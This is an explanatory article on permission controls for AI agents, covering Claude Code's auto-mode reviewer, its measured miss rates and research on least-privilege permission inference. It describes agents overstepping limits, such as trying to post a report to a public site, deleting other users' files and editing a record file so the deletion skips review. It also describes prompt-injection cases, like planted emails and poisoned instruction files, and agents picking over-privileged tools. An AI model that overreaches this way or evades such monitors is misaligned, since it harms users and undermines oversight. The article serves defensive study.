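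In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, which reach people who don't write software, such as the florist. An Anthropic help page already lists automatic approval as the default in the Claude Cowork side panel. The safety figures Anthropic published with the August announcement apply only to Claude Code.

### How the reviewer decides

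Claude Code first sorts actions by type. The agent can read files, search them and edit files inside the project folder without review. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), John Hughes explains that developers can inspect these edits afterwards through version control, software that records a project's history. Commands the user has specifically allowed, such as running the project's tests, also run without review, although auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow everything. Edits to certain sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, still need review.

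The remaining actions go to the reviewer, a separate language model. These include most commands, web requests, edits outside the project and actions through connected tools. The reviewer first does a fast check, answering yes or no without reasoning. It is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent carries it out immediately.

If the fast check flags the action, the same model looks at the same information again and reasons through the decision. It compares the action with a list of rules and with what the user asked for. The standard rules block actions such as sending sensitive data outside the project, permanently deleting files that existed before the session, and changing systems that customers rely on. The user can override many of these rules with a specific request, but a general one isn't enough. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't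 authorize the agent to force-push (overwrite the shared history of a project), but "force-push this branch" does.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do next.

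Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action at a prompt. The fallback stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through, but it also leaves the most disputed actions to a person, who may approve them as readily as Yan's participants did.

### Why the reviewer doesn't hear the agent's side

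The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, such as the contents of a web page or a list of files.

Hughes gives a separate reason for each omission. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations because an agent that has made a bad decision can write a persuasive justification for it, for example that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. The reviewer should judge what the agent does, and such a justification could mislead it. It doesn't see tool results because they can contain prompt injection, and instructions hidden in a web page can't directly influence a reviewer that never reads the page. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the reviewer can still block the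 action because the user never asked for it.

Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer everything, but the reviewer then performed worse on real cases of overreach. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The agent itself still reads the web page, so a separate program scans incoming material and adds a warning if the material looks like an attack. The reviewer doesn't see the results, so when the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't determine whose job it is, or whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

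### The error rates of March 2026

Hughes reports error rates on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second was 52 real cases of overreach that an employee refused or someone later flagged. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
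|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cleared about 95% of the false alarms from the first. It also cleared about one in nine actions that the first check had correctly flagged as overreach. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 are overreach. At these rates, the reviewer would block about eight of the 10 and about four of the 990 harmless actions.

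The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also moved the reviewer to a newer model since then.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed code changes), and the agent would overwrite shared history to do it. Hughes writes that the reviewer finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether it covers the full consequences. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

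### The reviewer against 1,053 people

An imperfect automated reviewer is an improvement if it does the job better than people do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

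The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

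The testers added almost nothing to the reviewer's protection. If both had checked every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This decline is unusually direct evidence of approval fatigue.

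The size of the gap is less certain. Anthropic sells the product, and it designed the study and reported the results itself. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. They were also professional testers rather than ordinary users of Claude Code.

The comparison also leaves out false blocks. Each session contributed one dangerous command, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode rarely blocks safe actions in ordinary use, but it comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version of the reviewer.

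The study describes people who approve nearly everything. Hughes wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

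These sessions involved real work, unlike the tester study. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which alone could produce a difference. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. However, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with every permission check off, so most of the protection came from the models rather than from auto mode.

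Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave the reviewer a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. Apollo told Anthropic about some attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others Anthropic had never seen.

### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Independent researchers got much worse results when they tested requests that left something out. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests covering four routine jobs: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting old files and deleting old branches (separate lines of work within a project). Each request has a clear goal, but many don't say exactly which items the agent may touch or how far it may go.

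Claude Code's agent made 253 changes in response. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized ones, partly because 36.8% of all the changes were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. Among the 160 changes it did examine, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues describe their tasks as a different kind of workload from Anthropic's, so they don't treat the result as contradicting the 17% figure.

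*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) used the same 128 tasks to compare the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each task came with a list of the items the agent was allowed to change. An action was out of scope if it affected anything else.

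| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two reviewers blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones.

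Each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, so the table is not a fair ranking of the reviewers. The number of tasks that ended with an unauthorized change is more useful to a deployer, because it reflects the agent and the reviewer together. Of the 128 tasks, 13 ended that way with Claude Code, 24 with Qwen Code and 54 with Codex.

### Why one reviewer can catch 89% and miss 54%

Anthropic's testers faced clearly dangerous commands, which a reviewer can recognise from the command's text and the user's request alone. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. These actions would have been fine if the user had wanted something slightly different.

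In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old artifacts, the files that experiments leave behind, for a certain range of tickets, which are numbered items on a team's list of work. The request doesn't say whose artifacts the agent may delete. The agent finds some that match but belong to another user, and proposes to delete them. The reviewer compares the proposal with the request and allows it.

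According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent should have deleted only the user's own artifacts. Yang and colleagues added that restriction to the request and resubmitted the same action, and this time the reviewer blocked it.

Anthropic's own reviewer is supposed to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This standard seems harsh when nobody mentioned a limit, since some users might want the whole range gone, whoever owns the files. Hughes describes a user who says "cancel my job", after which the agent picks the job with the most similar name. He writes that auto mode should block that because the job might belong to someone else.

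Making the reviewer stricter can't solve the problem alone, however. If it can't tell the user's artifacts from a colleague's, it has to block both or allow both. The same test found high rates of both misses and false blocks, as one would expect if the reviewer were guessing.

Artifact cleanup also exposed the gap in what auto mode reviews. When the usual deletion command wasn't available, the agents that Ji and colleagues tested often edited the file that recorded which artifacts existed. This had the same effect as deleting them, but it counted as an edit inside the project, so auto mode didn't send it to the reviewer. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorized actions in this group of tasks. Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached a reviewer, so their 54% doesn't include unreviewed edits like these.

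### Stronger models and more information

Using stronger models as reviewers did not reduce the misses, which suggests that poor judgment was not the only problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the recorded decisions to a stronger model from each company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request for the second, reasoned check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It therefore blocked much more legitimate work too, with false blocks rising from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorized actions.

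The researchers also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under identical instructions. Miss rates for out-of-scope actions ranged from 29% to 87%. The model setup that best separated these from authorized actions still missed 29% of them and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

Giving the models more information didn't reliably help either. On average, they missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions when they saw only the request and the agent's actions, 62% when they also saw the results of earlier actions, and 59% when they were also given details such as each item's owner. False blocks did fall, from 25% to 16%. The extra information reduced misses for Claude Sonnet 5 but increased them for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

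This is because a reviewer that learns a file belongs to a colleague, as in the artifact example, still can't tell whether the user meant to exclude colleagues' files.

### What happens when the user states the scope

Yang and colleagues then added to each request one statement of what the agent was allowed to change. For artifact cleanup, for example, the statement limited deletion to artifacts in the development area that belonged to the user, Alex, and to one named component of the software. It gave these conditions but didn't list individual files. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again.

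| Reviewer | Missed before | Missed after | Authorized actions blocked before | Authorized actions blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the earlier table because the researchers ran every decision again, and a reviewer doesn't always give the same answer twice. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. The improvement is far larger than this variation. Misses and false blocks also both fell, whereas Anthropic's second check had reduced one by increasing the other.

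Information about the items helped once the reviewer knew the rule. In the comparison under identical instructions, the scope statement cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of earlier actions cut it to 2%. Those results helped most with cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a number and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see those results, which protects it against prompt injection but makes this kind of limit harder to enforce.

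Some other misses happened because Codex's reviewer approved actions it had rated low for authorization when little could go wrong. The reviewer rates both how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorized it. In one run with scope statements, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them anyway. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

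The statements had an even greater effect on the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code completed 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%, and Codex 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to files it wasn't allowed to change. On these tasks, telling the agent its limits worked better than relying on a reviewer to catch violations afterwards.

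### Does this hand the burden back to the deployer?

Someone has to write the scope statement. Yang and colleagues wrote theirs knowing the correct answers, and they tested only complete and correct statements. A user who forgets that a folder contains other people's files won't think to exclude them in the statement.

Wording a request precisely also takes skill. When a request named the exact item to change, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When the request gave only a broad range, the agents went out of scope for 31% to 75% of requests. An experienced developer probably names the exact branch more often than a beginner. Neither benchmark compared experts with novices, so the competence gap is unknown, but some of it may now come from how users word requests rather than how they choose settings.

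The burden is still lighter than the one it replaces. The user doesn't need to understand commands or network settings to write a scope statement, because it is a sentence about her own work. She may not need many, since eight statements covered all 128 tasks. Claude Code's reviewer also reads the project's standing instructions, so a limit written there can apply to every later session.

A limit that the user mentions only in conversation is less secure. Claude Code summarises long conversations to save space, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer can lose a limit that the summary leaves out. Anthropic advises people who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action, but Yan's participants had difficulty setting firm rules in advance.

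The deployer can also configure auto mode by describing which code repositories, storage services and websites the reviewer should trust. Anthropic suggests writing these entries "the way you would describe your infrastructure to a new engineer", which is little help to someone who has never had infrastructure or engineers. But auto mode trusts very little by default, so a novice who skips this step mainly gets more blocked actions. A setup command can also draft the entries from the project's files and the agent's recent commands. Editing the reviewer's lists of rules by hand is riskier, because a custom list replaces the built-in one unless the user includes a special marker.

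Leaving out a scope statement gives the agent too much permission rather than too little. As with any excess permission, this can go unnoticed, even after the agent has deleted a colleague's files. The default is therefore safe for destinations the user hasn't mentioned, but much less safe for items in places the agent can already reach.

The agent could ask about the limits before it starts. Yang and colleagues recommend this when the scope is unclear, though they didn't measure how many questions it would take. Agents don't reliably ask on their own. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine requests, most of them vague in some way, and turned off approval for individual actions. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agents acted, depending on the product and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary.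 Signs that a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse barely made them more cautious. Auto mode may make this worse, since it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

More questions could bring back approval fatigue, but users seem to think about what the agent will do when they see the whole task at once. They rejected 39% of plans and only 3% of individual actions. If a plan listed each artifact the agent would delete, along with its owner's name, the user could notice her colleague's files even if she had never thought to mention them.

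## Computing an agent's permissions from its task

In least-privilege inference, a program reads the user's task before the agent starts, predicts the smallest set of permissions the task needs, and gives the agent only those. If the florist asks her assistant to list tomorrow's deliveries, the assistant gets permission to read her calendar but not her mail. She doesn't have to choose any settings. An automated reviewer, by contrast, leaves the agent able to do harm and tries to catch each harmful action in time.

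Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege in 1975, but companies never managed to apply it to each task an employee does. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this would have been too much work. Someone would have had to find out what each employee was about to do, decide what access it required and change the accounts, many times a day. Companies instead gave employees every permission their role might require. An agent's task, by contrast, arrives as text that a program can read, so a small model can decide what access it requires in a fraction of a second.

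### Agents choose stronger tools than they need

A simpler design would give the agent all its tools and trust it to use the least powerful one that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which tools agents choose when nothing restricts them. Each of their 544 scenarios had six tools that could do the job, three with modest permissions and three with more than the task required. To answer a question about a meeting, for example, an agent might use a tool that only reads the calendar, or one that also opens the user's email and files.

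Six of the eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Technical faults made the agents less careful. The researchers made some of the modest tools fail with problems such as connection errors, which extra permissions would not fix. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

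Labelling tools with their level of privilege helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models with these labels added to the tool descriptions. The labels reduced the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, they mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until less powerful ones had failed. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best combination of model and setup completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Stronger models released since these tests may behave better, but withholding the permission is much safer than relying on an agent that avoids powerful tools only about half the time.

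### Roles, tasks and forbidden combinations

Noyan tested least-privilege inference on 600 tasks from an imaginary company with six departments. The tasks came from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs, out of 15 that include reading the company database and sending email to outsiders. A language model produced the labels from the company's written policy, and an independent expert's labels agreed with them almost perfectly.

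An agent receives a permission only if the permission passes three checks. The role ceiling is a fixed list of the permissions each department may ever use. The task classifier, a small language model, reads the task and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. In the recommended setup, that estimate must be at least 80% to grant the most dangerous permissions, 60% for the middle group and 40% for the least dangerous.

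The last check looks for forbidden combinations, which are pairs of permissions that are much more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can read an uploaded document and also contact any website could send the document to a stranger, so a fixed rule removes its web access. Two similar rules cover the company database, with exceptions for departments whose work requires the combination.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100. It performed about as well overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that was given only six examples. Noyan concludes that the classifier won't need to improve as agents become more capable, because it classifies the user's request and doesn't have to interpret what the agent is doing.

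### Scoring one task

To measure how much danger each check removes, Noyan gives every permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent that holds all of them scores

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to fetch current exchange rates from a website and combine them with sales figures from the company database. The agent needs permission to read the database and permission to make web requests, each of which has a weight of 3. This pair is normally forbidden, but the company's policy lets analysts use it.

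| Permissions the agent holds | Weighted score | Share of the 31 points removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 0% |
| Everything the analyst's department may use | 22 | 29.0% |
| Only what this task needs | 6 | 80.6% |

Across the 100 test tasks, the role ceiling alone removed an average of 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Agents then still held permissions worth about 4.9 points on average, but only about 0.5 points of that was unnecessary, so even a perfect classifier could have removed only about 86%.

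Noyan points out a serious flaw in the score, which improves when any permission is removed, even one the task needs. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. If the classifier wrongly denied web access in the example, the agent's score would fall from 6 to 3 and the share removed would rise to 90.3%, but the analyst would get no exchange rates.

The rules against combining certain permissions made no measurable difference, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. If an attacker got around the classifier and left only the role ceiling in place, the rules would remove 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and none in the other three. They would also block 6% to 31% of those three departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks use only one permission of the pair, but lose it because the department's list contains both. Noyan suggests applying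 the rules while the agent works and blocking it only when it tries to use both permissions, but has not tested this.

### The trade-off between over-grants and under-grants

The classifier denied at least one necessary permission on 21% of the test tasks. The role ceiling raised this to 23% by removing needed permissions from two more tasks. The 84.4% reduction in exposure therefore left nearly a quarter of tasks without at least one permission they needed.

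Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system in a real company. The system had to deny a necessary permission on fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. None of the settings met both conditions.

| Classifier and setting | Average weight of unneeded permissions per task | Tasks denied something they needed | Precision |
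|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier, strictest | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 |
| Noyan's classifier, recommended | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 |
| Noyan's classifier, loosest | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended thresholds | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

Changing the thresholds only trades one kind of error for the other. Noyan favors under-grants because an attacker can't use a permission the agent never received. This reasoning is sound as far as attackers are concerned, but it assumes people will put up with tasks that fail because the agent lacks a permission.

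The list of permissions causes part of the problem. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all over-grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so the classifier can't grant access to one without the other. Noyan recommends splitting this permission. In a trial calculation, Noyan also replaced the classifier with a fixed list for decisions about external email. Precision rose to 0.940, and the share of tasks denied a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%. This was the only change that reduced both kinds of error, but it required someone to write the list.

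### Calculating the smallest set

If a service publishes a table of the permissions each operation requires, a program can look them up instead of guessing. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten services, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and Dropbox. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform, such as finding a message and sending a reply. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that are new. It then checks every operation against the approved permissions. The agent never sees the user's login credentials, so it can't bypass the check.

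The calculation is an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each permission *v*, let *x(v)* be 1 if the agent receives it and 0 if not, and let *cost(v)* be the number of operations that *v* allows. The program then has to

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), summed over all permissions v,

on the condition that at least one of the chosen permissions allows each operation in the plan.

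Choosing the narrowest permission for each operation can give an agent more access than it needs. In an invented example, an agent has to look up a calendar's name and list its events. The narrowest permission for the name allows 5 operations, and the narrowest for the events allows 6 others, for a total of 11. A single read-only permission that covers both tasks and allows only 8 operations would be a better choice. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations work with more than one permission.

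Zhu and colleagues also gave five language models the same tables and asked them to choose the permissions. The commercial models found the smallest set for 70% to 83% of the requests, while the two open models found it for 20% to 34%. MiniScope's calculation is exact and added at most a few percent to the agent's running time.

Using the same method, Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, already in use, that asked for more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, asked for permissions that allowed 50 operations, though its advertised features needed only 32. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails, even though the interface described it as read-only. However careful users were, they could avoid granting the extra permissions only by not connecting the service.

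However, a task does not always have a single smallest choice of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Microsoft Graph gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, and about 30% of the tasks Xu generated from its tables had several minimal choices, none of which was a smaller version of another. The share was 3.2% for comparable Google tasks.

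One of the Google cases is a request to read information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One sufficient permission allows 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. Another allows 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. A program that counts operations, as MiniScope does, would pick the first, while someone worried about sabotage would want the second. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request, which would help a specialist but would again leave the florist with the kind of choice she can't make.

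### Writing new rules for each task

Permissions like these are coarse. They can let an agent send email, but they can't limit the recipients to the florist's own customers. Some systems therefore have a language model write more detailed rules for each task, and an ordinary program enforces them.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a system that uses a language model to write rules for what an agent may do in each task. The model is given the user's request and any information the developer has marked as trustworthy, such as the user's contacts. It isn't given incoming mail, so an attacker can't influence the rules by hiding instructions in a message. In the paper's example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules let the agent send mail only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject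 line, and they don't let it delete anything. Each rule comes with a reason in plain language that a person can check.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14 without restrictions and 12 with Conseca. It also completed about 12 under a fixed rule that banned only deletion, and none under a rule that banned every change. They then planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security flaws. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when its task was only to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested.

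As that exception shows, Conseca can't predict which permissions an instruction in the mail will require if it never reads the mail. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the rules change as the agent works.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial rules only allow the agent to find that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes new rules that allow this. A separate program compares the old rules with the new ones. The new rules take effect at once unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. When a hostile message later includes an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, permission to send email counts as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

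On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated prompt injection attacks, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% without noticeably reducing the work the agent completed. For this test, Shi, He and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a user who knows little about security. This meant that the comparison of old and new rules blocked nothing. The improvement came from the language model, which usually wrote rules that didn't allow the attacker's action. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check, but the florist might not check them as carefully as a researcher would.

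### Predicting what a person would allow

A task may need information that the user doesn't want to share. An assistant booking a restaurant might reasonably ask for the florist's allergies, but she might prefer to mention them herself. The prediction program by Wu and colleagues deals with this by estimating what a person would allow rather than what a task requires. It combines a language model that looks for patterns in the person's earlier decisions with the technique online shops use to recommend products, which is to look at what similar people chose.

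The program's overall accuracy is 85.1%. Of the data it shared, 7.2% was data the user would have withheld. It also withheld 14.8% of the data the user would have shared. Accuracy rises to 94.4% if the program decides only when its confidence is high and leaves the other cases to the user. With no earlier decisions to learn from, accuracy falls to 66.9%. One to four earlier requests improved on this by 10.8%.

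A new user therefore gets the worst predictions when she also knows least about the product. Asking her a few questions during setup would help if her answers reflect what she wants, but Yan's participants often approved requests at a prompt after rejecting them in an example question.

### Removing a permission to see whether it matters

Another way to find out whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and retry the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to find malicious instruction files in software projects. Coding agents read instruction files to learn how a project works, and an attacker can add instructions to them.

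Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's instruction file includes a step to upload an archive to an outside computer first. Aletheia lists the permissions the file's instructions require, including a connection to that computer. It runs the task in a sandbox with all of these permissions, then again from the same starting point with one removed. If the renamed function passes the same tests both times, the task didn't require the removed permission, and Aletheia flags the file.

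Aletheia caught all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking each file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22. The method needs a task that can run several times without consequences and a test for whether it succeeded. Software projects often have both, but the florist can't send a customer the same reply four times to find out which permissions sending it requires.

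A marketplace could run such tests before anyone installs a product. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar removal test to 68,312 agent skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590 (9.6%) did something that at least one of their test tasks didn't call for. One skill recorded the user's working hours and sent the reports, along with details of the computer, to an outside account. The researchers then modified skills so that these actions ran only when a task called for them. This prevented 88.56% of the unnecessary actions, and every legitimate task they tested still worked. Marketplaces that did this routinely would protect people who have never heard of least privilege.

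### Low effort, formal rules and predictable enforcement

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and compared them on three qualities. A system requires little effort if users don't have to spell out their own rules. Its rules are formal if they have an exact meaning that software can analyse. Its enforcement is predictable if the same action always gets the same answer, with no language model deciding case by case.

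Twelve of the systems aim for low effort, eleven have formal rules and twelve have predictable enforcement. Of the twelve that aim for low effort, five also have predictable enforcement and two have formal rules, but none has all three. MiniScope and Progent have formal rules and predictable enforcement, but both may need the user's approval.

| System | What works out the permissions | What people still have to do |
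|---|---|---|
| Noyan's three checks | A classifier, within fixed limits | The company sets the limits for each role, and the user describes the task |
| MiniScope | An exact calculation from the agent's plan | The user approves each new permission |
| Conseca | A language model that sees only trusted information | The developer decides which information to trust, and the user describes the task |
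| Progent | A language model, with an exact check on changes | The user or a preset rule decides on expansions |
| Wu and colleagues' predictor | A model of the person's past choices | The user makes some decisions first |

Better engineering may not be enough to solve this problem. If users don't spell out their rules, something has to infer them from a request in everyday language. Formal rules and predictable enforcement can guarantee that the agent keeps to the inferred rules, but not that the inference was right. No program can check what the florist had in mind, whereas a certificate authority could check that a website's owner controlled the domain.

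The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined rarely emphasised any of the three qualities. They did let users change an agent's permissions later, which few of the research systems allow. This matters to a florist who hires a bookkeeper or starts selling online, because her agent may then need different permissions.

### Vague and poisoned requests

Methods that start from the task depend on how well the user describes it. "List tomorrow's deliveries" is easy to translate into permissions. "Sort out the Henderson wedding" could involve mail, the calendar, a supplier's website and a payment. A program that allows all four grants too much if the florist only needed to correct a delivery time, but calendar access alone would be too little if the florist wanted to order more roses.

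*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that the work required and granted sensitive ones that it didn't, so greater caution wouldn't solve the problem. A program also can't infer a limit that the user had in mind but didn't state, as Yang and colleagues found with the reviewers of coding agents.

An attacker may also tamper with the description. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description", and all 600 tasks were legitimate, so the 84.4% doesn't measure protection against this attack. A stranger can't alter a request the florist types herself, but if she pastes in a customer's email and writes "please deal with this", the customer's words become part of the task.

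The safest response is to fix the permissions before the agent reads anything from outside, as Conseca does. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. A program sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent sees the project's files, and any helper agents get permissions within that limit. But with fixed permissions, the agent can't complete a task like Alice's to-do list, whose requirements only become clear along the way.

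Some attacks need no extra permissions. As with NemoClaw's sandbox, a hostile email can still make the florist's assistant misuse the mail access its task requires. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from MiniScope's guarantees. Rules about recipients, like Conseca's and Progent's, can block some of these attacks, but they don't help when the attacker is a customer who is due a reply.

### When people switch the system off

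If 23% of tasks lack a necessary permission, a florist who gives her assistant ten tasks a day will see two or three fail. She will look for a setting that stops the failures, much as OpenClaw's owners did when their phones wouldn't connect.

Noyan's figures allow a rough estimate of what this would cost. With the ceiling and classifier on, an agent holds permissions worth an average of 4.85 points, and with everything granted it holds 31. If one user in five switched to full access, the average would be

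0.8 × 4.85 + 0.2 × 31 ≈ 10.1 points.

The reduction in exposure would then be about 67% instead of 84.4%. Average exposure would be higher than under role ceilings alone only if more than about two thirds of users switched the system off, assuming that nobody switched off the ceilings. But the people who switched the system off would get no protection, and they may well be the ones who run the most varied and risky tasks.

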